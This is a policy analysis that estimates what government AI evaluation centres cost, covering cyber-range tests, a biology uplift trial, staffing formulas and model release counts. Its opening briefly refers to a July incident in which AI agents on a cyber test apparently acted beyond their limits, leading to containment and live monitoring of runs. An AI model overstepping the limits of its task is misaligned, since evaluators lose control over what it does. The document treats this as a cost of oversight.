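Part of this cost is one-time, such as building AISI's tighter controls on internet access and its system for monitoring evaluations while they run. Other costs recur with each new test, because staff now have to justify any internet access and check that the task can be solved within the rules. In the July incident, some of the agents had received faulty instructions that made the task seem impossible to complete within its limits. An evaluator that restricts internet access may also have to supply the software and information that a real attacker could find online, or the test will understate what the model can do.

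Monitoring costs money for as long as a model is running. The 12 GPT-6.2 Astra runs took about 185 hours in total. Paying someone to watch each run separately would cost about $18,000, nine times the cost of the model usage. Software can watch many runs at once, but the evaluator still needs someone available to stop a run, day or night. Keeping one person on duty throughout the four days of testing would cost about $9,000, before any night-shift premium.

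Anyone budgeting before the summer of 2026 had little reason to include all this. AISI had considered the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Its spending on cyber tests before July 2026 therefore understates what the same tests cost now. The work also continued after testing resumed, and on 23 October AISI (2026) published a separate investigation into why the main model involved had behaved as it did.

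### What one cyber evaluation might cost

AISI published the Zero Energy results on 1 December, 18 days after it finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra. One person working on the report for that period would cost about $10,000. Adding this to the other inputs gives a rough cost for testing one model on one range, based on deliberately modest assumptions about staff numbers.

| Input | When it arises | Assumption | Cost |
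|---|---|---|---|
| Building the range | Once | Four people for five months | $338,000 |
| Human comparison | Once per test | Three specialists for two weeks | $23,000 |
| Elicitation | Per model | Two specialists for two weeks | $16,000 |
| Model usage | Per model | 12 runs at $168 | $2,000 |
| Live monitoring | Per model | One person on duty for four days and nights | $9,000 |
| Transcripts and specialist judgement | Per model | Two working days for each of 12 runs | $19,000 |
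| Reporting | Per model | One person for 18 days | $10,000 |
| Keeping containment up to date | Per period | Ten people for nine weeks | $350,000 |

The work repeated for each model costs $56,000, less than 4% of which is for model usage. The range and the human comparison add $361,000, so testing the first model would cost about $417,000, excluding containment. If *k* models are tested before the test needs replacing, the average cost per model is $56,000 + $361,000/*k*, or about $146,000 each for four models.

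The number of models a test can usefully evaluate therefore matters far more than the price of a run. Zero Energy may not be useful for many. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". Two models have now solved it every time, so it can no longer show whether a stronger model is more dangerous, though it can still show whether a weaker one has caught up.

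A full evaluation covers several risks and also attacks the model's safeguards, so it costs a multiple of these sums. The multiple is smaller than the number of tests because tests can share some containment, monitoring and reporting. A body that only screens a model could skip much of the elicitation and use an existing range, which would cut its cost per model to tens of thousands of dollars.

### When people are the test

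Some evaluations need human participants, because a model may answer biology questions better than experts do and still be of little help to a beginner who has never worked in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much models help such beginners. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters, and 76 to use the internet but no AI models.

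The participants worked in a biosafety laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for eight weeks, in four-hour sessions, five days a week. They had five tasks, such as growing cells and producing a harmless virus, which together modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no help with the science. The main outcome was whether a participant completed three specific tasks. Four people with AI models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three, so the trial found no significant benefit. However, the group with AI models got further through the intermediate steps of most tasks.

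The participants attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions, about 22,600 hours in total, or 11 years of full-time work. Hong and colleagues paid them by the hour, with a bonus for finishing. At $15 an hour, the Massachusetts minimum wage at the time, their time alone would cost about $340,000. The trial also needed materials, supervision, daily DNA sequencing and separate laboratory space for the two groups. To keep the assessment fair, most staff did not know which group a participant belonged to. That required two coordinators to carry samples, an independent statistician to assign the groups and an outside committee to decide who had attended enough sessions.

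Model usage was trivial by comparison. The heaviest user consumed 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks. Even if all 77 people had used that many, the total would have equaled the tokens used in about one and a half Zero Energy runs.

Even this trial was too small to settle its main question. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with AI models to complete the main tasks, a difference that about 150 participants would have been enough to detect. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard approximation, raising that chance to 90% would take about 870 participants, whose pay at $15 an hour would total $1.9 million. A larger pilot study might have revealed the problem earlier and would have cost less than a trial six times the size.

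A trial like this takes too long to be part of each model's pre-release testing. Developers released two major models during the eight weeks, and the results appeared six months after the last session. A government body might instead run one every year or two and use the results to interpret cheaper tests, for example to estimate how much practical help to expect from a model with a given score on virology questions. That relationship may change if newer models are better at guiding beginners, so the body would need to budget for repeat trials.

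A body can also decide that a question no longer justifies the expense of human trials. Ghanem said AISI's cyber team was doing fewer trials on subjects such as targeted phishing because other evidence had already established the risk well enough. A budget can reasonably leave out human trials in areas where this is true, but omitting them for biology is harder to defend while the best trial remains inconclusive.

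### Cheaper models and longer tests

Newer models can do the same work for less. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy for 61% less than GPT-6 Astra and in just over a third of the time. Two models from one developer are too few to show how fast costs are falling in general.

Evaluators get only part of this benefit because they mostly test the newest models on the hardest tasks. AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) reports that tests that bring out a model's full ability are becoming longer and more expensive, and that some now need hundreds of millions of tokens. AISI found earlier that fixed compute limits can understate the abilities of newer models in particular. An evaluator that kept its token limits constant would therefore limit its costs but get increasingly misleading results.

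Evaluators can save computing without lowering the limits by stopping work on a task once the estimate is precise or stable enough. AISI released a tool called optstop that does this. Six straight successes on Zero Energy would have supported 95% confidence in a success rate above 60%. If that was all AISI needed to know, it could have used the other six runs on a task where the model sometimes failed. The stopping rule has to be part of the statistical analysis, because an evaluator who stops when the results look good will get biased estimates.

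It is hard to say whether the computing bill will rise or fall, but it is a small part of the recurring cost. If model usage became ten times cheaper and nothing else changed, the $56,000 recurring cost of the cyber evaluation would fall by about $1,800. If the evaluator instead bought ten times as many runs for the same $2,000, the margin of error would shrink to a little under a third of its former size. Staff would then have 120 transcripts to examine instead of 12, which would cost $187,000 at two days each. Cheaper models will lower the cost of evaluation substantially only if software can also do much of the reading, test building and monitoring, and the evaluator can show that the software is reliable enough.

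## Building a budget from tasks and staff

A government body has to test for several risks, keep its tests up to date, brief officials, and pay its specialists between evaluations as well as during them, so its budget must cover much more than one cyber test of one model. A bottom-up estimate lists these tasks, assigns staff and other inputs to each, and adds up their costs. The Institute for Progress's $84 million estimate for CAISI is the fullest public example. The Federation of American Scientists' range of $67–155 million is for a more ambitious centre.

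### The method as an algorithm

Official guides to cost estimating follow much the same sequence. CAPE's *DoW Cost Estimating Guide* (2025), written by the Pentagon's cost assessment office for military programmes, begins with defining the programme and the basis of the estimate. It then moves through data, methods and a cost model to initial results, which the estimator revises as necessary. For an evaluation body, the steps would be:

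1. Decide what the body must produce: which models it tests, for which risks, and to what level of credibility.
2. Break this down into tasks, such as building a cyber range or reading transcripts.
3. For each task, estimate how many hours it takes from each kind of specialist and how often it recurs in a year.
4. Divide the hours by the number one person can actually work in a year. The result is the number of FTE.
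5. Multiply the FTE of each kind by their fully loaded cost.
6. Add the costs that do not depend on the number of staff, such as secure buildings and some computing and contracts.
7. Vary the least certain inputs to see how far the total moves, and improve those that matter most.

Suppose a task recurs *q* times a year and takes *h* hours each time, and a person who does it costs *c* a year and works *H* productive hours a year. The task then costs *q* × *h* × *c* / *H* a year. The budget is the sum of these amounts over all tasks and kinds of staff, plus the costs from step 6.

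In the Zero Energy example, elicitation, monitoring, reading transcripts and reporting took about 550 staff hours for one model on one range. If a full evaluation consisted of ten tests of that size, it would take 5,500 hours. A federal employee is paid for 2,080 hours a year but might have 1,700 left after leave, holidays and training. Each model would therefore need 3.2 FTE, not counting the time to build new tests or manage the team.

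Leaving out step 6 can make an estimate far too low, as two Congressional Budget Office (CBO) cost estimates show. CBO's *H.R. 9720* (2024) covers a bill that would have had NIST design a voluntary process for reporting AI security incidents. CBO counted three employees at $250,000 each a year and arrived at $3 million over five years. CBO's *H.R. 8283* (2026) covers a bill against foreign entities that gain illicit access to American AI models. That bill would need only five FTE but cost $35 million over 2026–2031, because the government would also have to run online platforms for sharing information about threats. Five people at $270,000 a year, the rate that CBO (2024) used for a NIST employee working on AI guidelines, would cost about $8 million over six years, so an estimate that stopped at step 5 would have included less than a quarter of the cost.

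### How the Institute for Progress reached $84 million

The Institute for Progress took its list of tasks from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and the Commerce Secretary's announcement of CAISI's duties. It priced two versions of CAISI. The limited version, at $26 million a year, would run basic evaluations of new American and foreign models for the most serious risks, write baseline standards and do a little work with industry and other countries. The equipped version, at $84 million, would carry out every task on the list.

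The institute used the same cost per person in both versions. It assumed a salary of $195,200, the top step in Washington in 2025 for GS-15, the highest grade on the standard federal pay scale. It multiplied this by 1.8 to get a fully loaded cost of $351,360, which it rounds to $350,000.

It then grouped the equipped centre's tasks into four workstreams and published a cost for each. Dividing these costs by $351,360 gives almost whole numbers, which are very probably the headcounts used to calculate them.

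| Workstream | Annual cost | Implied staff |
|---|---|---|
| Bring AI expertise into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Develop evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitor AI progress and run evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Share findings, work on international standards and coordinate with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
| Total | $52.0 million | 148 |

The centre also needs leaders, administrators and people to prepare briefings. The institute assumed one of these support staff for every six to ten other staff. It added 10% to the staff bill for other overhead, then added 10% of the new total for contracts and grants and 8% of that same total for computing.

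| Step | One support post per ten staff | One support post per six staff |
|---|---|---|
| Workstreams | $52.0 million | $52.0 million |
| Add support staff (15 or 25) | $57.2 million | $60.7 million |
| Add 10% overhead | $62.9 million | $66.7 million |
| Add 10% for contracts and 8% for computing | $74.2 million | $78.7 million |

These steps give a total $5 million to $10 million short of $84 million. The institute refers readers to a public spreadsheet for the full calculation, but web searches do not find it. A staff of 184 would close the gap. That would include 36 support staff, or about one for every four others, so perhaps the institute counted some of the leaders or briefing staff separately from its stated ratio. The gap is 6–12% of the total, which is small compared with the uncertainty about how many people the work requires. The calculations below use 184 staff because that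 number reproduces the published figure.

At the same prices and percentages, the limited centre's $26 million would pay for about 57 people.

### What moves the total

Apart from the choice of headcount, the whole calculation is a chain of multiplications:

184 × $195,200 × 1.8 × 1.10 × 1.18 = $83.9 million

A 10% error in headcount or salary therefore changes the total by 10%, or $8.4 million. The computing share affects the total much less because it is only one part of the last factor. Each percentage point adds about $0.7 million.

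| Changed assumption | Annual total |
|---|---|
| None | $84 million |
| Half as many staff (92) | $42 million |
| Half as many again (276) | $126 million |
| Average salary of $145,500 | $63 million |
| Average salary of $250,000 | $107 million |
| Computing at 25% of the staff and overhead bill | $96 million |
| Computing at 50% of that bill | $114 million |

Each additional person adds $456,000 to the budget, including overhead, contracts and computing. Obernolte said at a House hearing in July 2026 that CAISI really needs "closer to $100 million a year", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. At the institute's cost of $456,000 per person, $100 million would pay for about 219 people.

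The formula overstates how much higher salaries add to the budget. Raising one person's salary by $100,000 adds $234,000 to the total, because the formula raises every other cost in proportion. But a better-paid scientist does not need a larger office or more computing. If only benefits rose with pay, at the 37% in NIST's request for CAISI, the increase would cost about $137,000. Paying everyone $250,000 would then bring the budget to about $98 million instead of $107 million. Where the law allows them, higher salaries are therefore a cheaper way to improve a centre than the formula implies.

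The Institute for Progress acknowledges that its flat salary overstates administrators' pay and understates that of senior technical staff. If the 36 support staff earned $120,000, 30 senior researchers earned $300,000 and everyone else earned $195,200, the total would rise by only about $1 million, because the two errors nearly cancel. They would not cancel in a centre made up mostly of senior researchers.

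### Whether $350,000 is the right price for a person

The institute based its multiplier of 1.8 on a fiscal 2025 budget submission for NIST's laboratories, in which internal costs were 1.78 times salaries. It left contracts and grants out of this ratio and added them later. The same calculation on newer figures for NIST's programme covering AI, quantum science and biotechnology gives similar ratios of 1.73 for actual spending in 2025 and 1.91 for the 2027 base.

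Because this ratio already includes equipment, supplies and utilities, the extra 10% for "other overhead" may count some costs twice. Without the 10%, the estimate for the equipped centre would fall to $76 million.

CBO's rates of $250,000 and $270,000 may be lower than the institute's $350,000 because they cover less. A salary of $195,200 plus 37% for benefits comes to $267,000, close to CBO's higher rate. The institute's remaining $84,000 would then pay for premises, equipment and other internal costs. An estimate that used CBO's rate for a body with secure rooms and its own test networks would have to add the cost of these facilities separately.

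The administration's request for CAISI is a better test because it lists actual posts. NIST asks for 34, of which 29 are technical and five are for managers, an analyst and administrators. That is about one support post for every six technical posts, which matches one end of the institute's range. The average salary is $145,500, a quarter less than the institute assumed.

NIST pays its staff less than the institute does, but the centre's internal costs per post would be almost as high because NIST plans to spend more on equipment and utilities for each person. With all 34 posts filled and NIST's other spending kept at the first-year level, those costs would be about $331,000 per post, 6% below the institute's figure.

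The larger difference is in spending on work done outside the centre. Contracts, outside services and grants make up $6.5 million (41%) of NIST's $16.05 million increase, while contracts and grants make up about 8% of the institute's estimate. If NIST's outside work is included, each of its filled posts would cost $522,000, and 184 people at that rate would cost $96 million.

NIST's request includes some equipment it would not need to buy every year, so $96 million may be too high for an established centre. But 10% for contracts looks low, because the work depends on specialists whom the government finds hard to hire. AISI, for example, needed an outside security company to help build a single cyber range.

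The two sources agree more closely on how many people a given sum will fund. At the institute's $456,000 per person, NIST's increase would fund 35 people, one more than the number of posts in the request. This supports the institute's total cost per person, but not its breakdown of that cost. It also makes the similarity between the $26 million estimate and the $27 million request somewhat more meaningful, since both appear to describe a centre of fewer than 60 people.

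### Pay limits and empty posts

A bottom-up estimate assumes that the body can hire the staff it lists at the pay it has budgeted. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's top science and technology official, told the July hearing that CAISI needed experts who could easily earn more in the private sector, FedScoop reported. He wanted an organisation that could recruit talented people for "tours of duty".

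The Institute for Progress says that senior researchers and team leaders will need salaries above the GS-15 maximum. Federal law lets NIST get around that limit by using separate pay scales for senior scientific and technical posts, or by appointing people to the "excepted service", which is exempt from the usual competitive hiring rules. NIST also has a special authority to hire people with critical expertise outside the normal process. A 2024 House bill would have extended that authority from 2027 to 2029, according to CBO's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024). A Senate bill would extend it through 2035, according to an unofficial summary, congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). If Congress let the authority lapse, NIST could hire fewer of the most important staff with any budget increase.

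Short tours of duty leave posts empty and require experienced staff to spend time training newcomers. If each person stays for two years and finding a replacement takes three months, about 20 of the equipped centre's 184 posts would be empty at any time. Empty posts save salary but reduce the number of evaluations the centre can finish. The institute's published estimate makes no deduction for vacancies, while NIST deducts 25% from the first year's pay.

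Growth would also take time. NIST's whole AI programme, including CAISI, has 82 FTE in 2026, fewer than half the equipped centre's 184. If CAISI began with the limited centre's 57 people and added 34 a year, the number in NIST's request, it would need almost four years to reach 184. Giving it $84 million in the first year would not make it an equipped centre immediately, although it could spend some of the money on contractors.

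NIST's *Careers at CAISI*, last updated on 30 September 2026, lists six teams, including ones for cyber, chemical and biological risks, and states that none is hiring. Staff must be American citizens and work in person in Washington or San Francisco. The citizenship rule excludes many AI researchers, regardless of the salary the centre can offer.

### Where the headcount comes from

Headcount affects the total more than any other input and is the least documented. The Institute for Progress spoke to members of leading evaluation organisations and compared its headcount figures with staffing at similar bodies, including AISI. People who run evaluations know how long the work takes and which parts outsiders forget, but they also tend to think their field needs more people, and some of their organisations might win contracts from a larger CAISI.

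The comparison with AISI makes the estimate less independent than its method suggests. If the institute adjusted its headcounts to resemble AISI's, the estimate is partly based on AISI, and its similarity to AISI's budget does not independently confirm it.

The published appendix describes tasks but doesn't give the number of models or the hours per evaluation, which steps 3 and 4 require. The headcount still allows an estimate of capacity. At 3.2 FTE per full evaluation, the 39 people who monitor AI progress and run evaluations could fully evaluate about 12 models a year if they did nothing else. But the institute also wants this group to study foreign AI adoption, work with intelligence agencies and help set up a centre where companies report AI-enabled attacks. If those duties took half its time, the group could evaluate about six models a year.

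That result depends on the assumption that each model needs ten tests as laborious as Zero Energy. Many tests are simpler, and software could do some of the work. With five such tests per model, the same people could evaluate twice as many models. Stating these quantities in an estimate would let readers replace the ones they disagreed with, which they can't do with the institute's appendix because it gives only a total of 39 people.

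The biggest group, 70 people, builds evaluations and writes standards. The institute expects this work to shrink after the first wave because it assumes finished evaluation suites will last for years. It would then move staff to running tests. It says its figures for research on backdoors and resistance to attack are conservative, because many more people could usefully work on these problems but outsiders can do much of the research. It assigns few people to testing general abilities, which industry already measures well. These staffing numbers reflect choices about what the government should do itself, and another estimator could defend larger or smaller ones.

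Only part of the $84 million pays for evaluation. The two workstreams that build and run tests account for 109 of the 148 workstream staff. If support and other costs are divided in the same proportion, these two workstreams cost about $62 million, which still includes the work on standards. The other $22 million or so pays for bringing expertise into government, representing American interests abroad and coordinating with industry. An estimate of the cost of testing models should therefore start from $62 million, though CAISI as the administration has defined it needs the full $84 million.

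### Work borrowed from other agencies

The Institute for Progress lowered its estimate of CAISI's headcount because other agencies would share some of the work. It expects the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security to help develop tests for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. This makes sense because those departments have specialists and secret data that CAISI would otherwise have to duplicate.

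But borrowing only moves a cost to another budget. President Biden's request for fiscal 2025 included $50 million for the institute that became CAISI and another $37 million for the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Statement on President's FY25 Budget Request* (2024). The nuclear agency's work would have added almost three-quarters to the cost of the institute alone. A budget that lists only CAISI's share can be accurate for CAISI but badly understate what the government spends.

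The other agencies may also have few staff to lend. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), which drew on interviews with practitioners, found that the government's AI teams, including those in the national laboratories, are typically small and overextended. Most American experts in AI security work outside government. An agency might lend a biologist for a planned evaluation but refuse during a crisis, when it needs that person itself.

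NIST's own request sets aside little for such help. It includes $579,000 for goods and services from other federal bodies, under 4% of the increase. CAISI may expect other agencies to work without charge, for example by lending staff while continuing to pay them, which federal rules allow. The Institute for Progress mentions staff loans and selling evaluations to other agencies as stopgaps, but judges that such measures could not sustain even the limited centre.

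An estimator can avoid the problem by adding a second total for the whole government. That total would price the borrowed hours at the lending agency's rates and include a reserve for replacing the help if the agency did not provide it. If the equipped centre had to hire 20 more weapons specialists, its budget would rise by about $9 million.

### Whether 8% is enough for computing

The equipped centre's computing share comes to about $5.7 million a year. That would pay for running the suite of 50 long cyber tasks on 68 models at $84,000 per model, many more models than the staff could evaluate.

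Longer tests could use up the computing budget much faster. If each attempt used 500 million tokens at the same price per token, the suite would cost $575,000 per model and the budget would cover only about ten models. The staff could handle roughly that many, so 8% looks adequate for a body that tests models on the developers' computers and pays ordinary prices.

It could be too little for a body that hosts models itself, trains them further to bring out hidden abilities or runs large automated searches for jailbreaks. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, repeating OpenAI's 700,000-hour search on GPT-5.6 once would cost $2.1 million, more than a third of the centre's annual computing budget. Because computing needs depend on the tests, an estimator should calculate them from the number and length of runs, not as a percentage of staff costs.

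### A centre with its own secure site

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes expanding CAISI into "CAISI+". CAISI+ would employ 80 to 150 technical staff and cost $67–155 million a year, plus $155–275 million to set up. Besides evaluating models, it would research how to make AI reliable and controllable, and would give emergency warnings directly to the president and the National Security Council.

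The memo suggests that technical research would take 40–60% of the staff, security operations such as simulated attacks 25–35%, policy and strategy 10–15%, and support 15–20%. If the first two groups are the technical staff, they make up about 73% of the total, using the midpoint of each range. CAISI+ would then employ between 110 and 206 people, a range that includes the Institute for Progress's figure of 184.

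At the institute's $456,000 per person, those people would cost $50 million to $94 million a year, including ordinary contracts and computing. The federation's annual figure is $17 million to $61 million higher, and the difference would have to cover running the secure site, plus any higher pay and additional research. This calculation assumes that the smallest staff goes with the smallest budget, but headcount alone cannot account for the upper end of the budget range.

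The estimates differ even more clearly on set-up cost, because the institute's has no separate amount for it. The federation wants an "air-gapped" facility, with no connection to outside networks, that could resist attacks by hostile states and would meet Security Level 5 in a scheme from the research organisation RAND. The centre would need this protection to hold a closed model's weights, the numerical values that make it work, because anyone who stole them could run the model without its safeguards. Some tests would also use secret data, for example about nuclear weapons.

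The computers would be a small part of the expense. The memo cites an estimate that evaluating and verifying frontier models would take 128 to 512 advanced AI chips, compared with 200,000 in xAI's Colossus cluster. If each chip cost $50,000, including its share of servers and networking, the hardware would cost between $6 million and $26 million. Most of the set-up money would therefore have to go to other things, most obviously protecting the chips.

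This is also where the estimate is least certain. The memo cites researchers at Gladstone AI, a consulting firm, who found that no existing data centre or AI company was secure enough, so reaching the required level would take new research. Nobody has built a site of this kind, so an estimator can't price it from past projects, as they could an office. The schedule also looks optimistic, since construction would begin 12 to 18 months into the project and the centre would reach full capacity from month 18.

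If the government spread the set-up cost evenly over ten years, CAISI+ would cost $82 million to $183 million a year. Over five years, which may be more realistic if the equipment ages quickly, it would cost $98 million to $210 million. Only these totals include the price of the site, so a comparison of the centres' full costs should set them against the institute's $84 million.

The federation proposes to limit this expense by building in stages and running less sensitive tests on Energy Department computers. IAPS, a think tank that summarized the memo, adds that CAISI+ would use the Energy and Defense Departments' classified facilities for top-secret work that the Commerce Department cannot originate. CAISI+ could also borrow facilities while the secure site was being built, though their owners would have to make room for the work and pay some of its cost.

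The Federation of American Scientists warns that the centre would need a sufficiently secure site to host a closed model's weights without an unacceptable risk of theft. Without one, it could still do a great deal with the kind of access OpenAI gave AISI for GPT-5.6. Models whose weights are already public, including many of the Chinese ones that CAISI tests, need no protection against theft, but the centre still has to contain them during dangerous tests. The site is therefore worth its price mainly if the government wants to examine the inside of closed models on its own computers, and if developers hand over the weights willingly or because Congress compels them to.

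## How the work grows with model releases

The Institute for Progress budgeted 39 people to monitor AI progress and run evaluations, but it did not say how many models they would test. That number depends on release cadence, meaning how many models need testing in a period and how close together they are released. Developers set the cadence, and an evaluation body can only decide which releases to test.

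### Which releases count

A new model is the most obvious reason for a test, but people count new models differently. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025) counts one model for each new training run. The Chinese developer DeepSeek made its R1 model by training its V3 model further, so the paper counts the two as one. An evaluator would probably want to test both, because further training can add abilities or weaken safeguards. The paper notes that some of these variants could be significant in their own right.

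Two products sometimes need only one set of capability tests. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model and differ only in their safeguards. An evaluator could measure the model's abilities once and then test each set of safeguards.

Updates are harder to classify. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a law that would require CAISI to test the most capable models before their release. Khan (2026) reviewed the proposal line by line in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The proposal calls for clear thresholds for when a new version needs another test, but leaves lawmakers or CAISI to set them. A low threshold could require dozens of extra tests a year, while a high one could let a developer make large changes through a series of small updates without another test.

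Other companies also modify models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) notes that regulation could cover a company that adds its own software around someone else's model. Anyone can download the files of an open-weight model, so the number of modified versions has no practical limit. An evaluation body can't test them all, but it can test the original and a version that its own staff have trained not to refuse dangerous requests.

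Public release counts leave out models that developers use internally but don't release, so a body that had to test these models would need developers to report how many they had. Under OpenAI's proposal, private organisations would periodically assess highly capable internal models, separately from the CAISI test before release.

### How many models developers release

OpenAI releases about eight models a year or about 65, depending on the definition. The table compares three counts. The 2025 figures come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which uses Epoch AI's list of models notable for their performance, cost, use or influence. The flagship figures come from *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 新智元. The broadest count comes from LM Market Cap's *AI Model Release Tracker*, a commercial website.

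| Developer | Notable models in 2025 | Flagships, 1 January to 22 September 2026 | All releases over 180 days, to autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 19 | 6 | 32 |
| Google | 12 | – | 18 |
| Alibaba | 11 | – | 11 |
| Anthropic | 7 | 8 | 16 |
| xAI | 5 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 4 | – | 7 |
| Meta | 3 | – | 9 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | 3 | – | 8 |

The tracker's numbers are high because it includes small, specialised and slightly revised models, such as one that Zhipu AI adapted for legal work. Few of these would need a full evaluation, although somebody would have to check which ones do.

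新智元 also counted at least 28 flagships from ten Chinese developers over the same period. Together with the 14 from OpenAI and Anthropic, that makes 42 in 265 days, or about 58 a year. The true number is higher because the count leaves out Google, xAI and Meta.

Flagship releases have become much more frequent. Segreto's *The Release Clock* counts 12 from seven leading developers in 2024, 24 in 2025 and 23 in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI's broader list of notable models shows no such growth, with 119 for 2023, 98 for 2024 and 95 for 2025, according to Stanford HAI. The latest figures may rise because Epoch AI keeps adding older models. However, its list includes many models that a government would have no reason to test. Segreto's count is closer to what an evaluation body needs, although it depends on one author's judgement of what a flagship is.

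The number of frontier developers is a poor guide to the amount of evaluation work, since two developers alone released 14 flagship models in under nine months. Khan puts the number of developers at roughly five and suggests that the government could therefore assess them itself, without building up a network of private assessors, but accepts that the volume of work could grow as versions and internal models multiply.

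The testing bodies' own counts are much lower. AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, reported in July that AISI had tested "more than 30" of the most advanced models and had over 100 technical staff (DSIT, 2026). The report gives no starting date for the count, but if it runs from AISI's founding in November 2023 to March 2026, AISI tested about a dozen models a year. For CAISI, NIST counts published reports rather than models tested. It expects eight reports in 2027 if Congress grants the extra money, which would be only about one for every seven flagships at the 2026 rate.

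These counts don't show how thorough each evaluation was. AISI's 30 could include both full evaluations and screenings that took a few days, so dividing its staff or budget by 30 would not give the cost of an evaluation.

### What forecasters expected

Kumar and Manning forecast the number of models from the computing power used to train them, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps. They assumed that the computing power available for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year and that developers would use 40% of it to train released models, falling to 30% from 2027. They also assumed that the largest training run would take between 5% and 50% of the computing power for released models, and divided the rest among smaller models in the same pattern as from 2017 to 2023.

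The results depend on whether the threshold is fixed or moves with the largest model.

| Models covered | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP, total by year's end | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP, total by year's end | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 |
| At least a tenth of the largest model's training compute, new each year | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 |

In the table's median forecasts, the number of models newly covered by a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would double from 17 in 2026 to 34 in 2028. That number would hardly change if the threshold moved with the largest model, because the largest training run grows along with the others. A law with a fixed threshold therefore commits the government to a growing testing budget unless officials keep raising the threshold.

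The early evidence fits the forecast well. Around the middle of 2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and a straight line between Kumar and Manning's figures for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025 gives 34. But Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models also exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP. The 2026 forecasts are harder to check because several leading developers no longer disclose the size of their models or training data. Epoch AI can estimate training compute from test scores, but those estimates are off by an average factor of 2.2, which is enough to put many models on the wrong side of a threshold.

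The forecast of 15 models near the frontier in 2026 and the count of 42 flagships by 22 September measure different things. Kumar and Manning forecast large training runs, while a flagship may be an update of an existing model, or may come from a small developer and use much less than a tenth of the computing power of the largest model. An evaluation body can't assume that each large training run will lead to only one test.

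Even for large training runs, the range is wide. Their 90% interval for 2026 is 6 to 29 models. When they applied their method to past years, it gave a median of nine models near the frontier for 2021, but there had been 19. Epoch AI's forecast, made a month later, has a similar spread. Epoch expected around 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one.

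### A formula for the workload

A body can convert such counts into staff with a simple sum:

staff-weeks = full tests × effort per full test + partial tests × effort per partial test + suites rebuilt × effort per suite + fixed work

A partial test covers only what is likely to have changed since the last evaluation. Fixed work includes management, briefings and security. The number of full-time equivalents (FTE) is the total person-weeks of work divided by the weeks a person works in a year, here 44.

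The quantities in the next table are invented to show how the formula works. They are not estimates for CAISI or AISI.

| Work | Invented inputs | Staff-weeks | FTE | FTE if releases double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full tests | 20 at 60 staff-weeks | 1,200 | 27 | 55 |
| Partial tests | 40 at 10 staff-weeks | 400 | 9 | 18 |
| Suites rebuilt | 6 at 150 staff-weeks | 900 | 20 | 20 |
| Fixed work | 15 people | 660 | 15 | 15 |
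| Total (rounded) | | 3,160 | 72 | 108 |

Testing takes 1,600 staff-weeks, or 36 FTE. Doubling the releases doubles only the testing, so the body needs 51% more people. A smaller body with the same suites and fixed work would need a smaller percentage increase, because testing would make up less of its total work.

The mix of 20 full and 40 partial tests was invented, but it is close to the pace of releases in 2026. At the rates 新智元 reported, OpenAI and Anthropic together release about 19 flagship models a year, and the ten Chinese developers together release about 39. A body that fully tested the OpenAI and Anthropic models and partially tested the Chinese ones would need 35 FTE for testing.

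Other definitions lead to very different numbers. If every model counted received a full test at 60 staff-weeks, the testing staff would range from 20 to about 300:

| Models tested | Number a year | FTE for full tests |
|---|---|---|
| Near the frontier, by Kumar and Manning's median for 2026 | 15 | 20 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic flagships, at the 2026 rate | 19 | 26 |
| Those plus flagships from ten Chinese developers | 58 | 79 |
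| All releases by the eight busiest developers, as counted by LM Market Cap | 221 | 301 |

No sensible body would fully test all 221, but if an estimate describes CAISI's work only as "test frontier models", it could mean any of the first three.

Effort per test matters as much as the number of tests. Ten cyber tests as laborious as Zero Energy would take about 142 staff-weeks per model, more than twice the 60 assumed here. At that rate, the 20 full and 40 partial tests would need 74 FTE instead of 36, about the same increase as doubling the number of releases would cause.

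### How long an evaluation suite lasts

The Institute for Progress assumed that finished suites would last for many years. In the formula, the number of suites rebuilt each year equals the number in use divided by how long they last. With 12 suites at 150 staff-weeks each, the rebuilding staff would be:

| Average life of a suite | Suites rebuilt a year | FTE |
|---|---|---|
| Five years | 2.4 | 8 |
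| Two years | 6 | 20 |
| One year | 12 | 41 |
| Six months | 24 | 82 |

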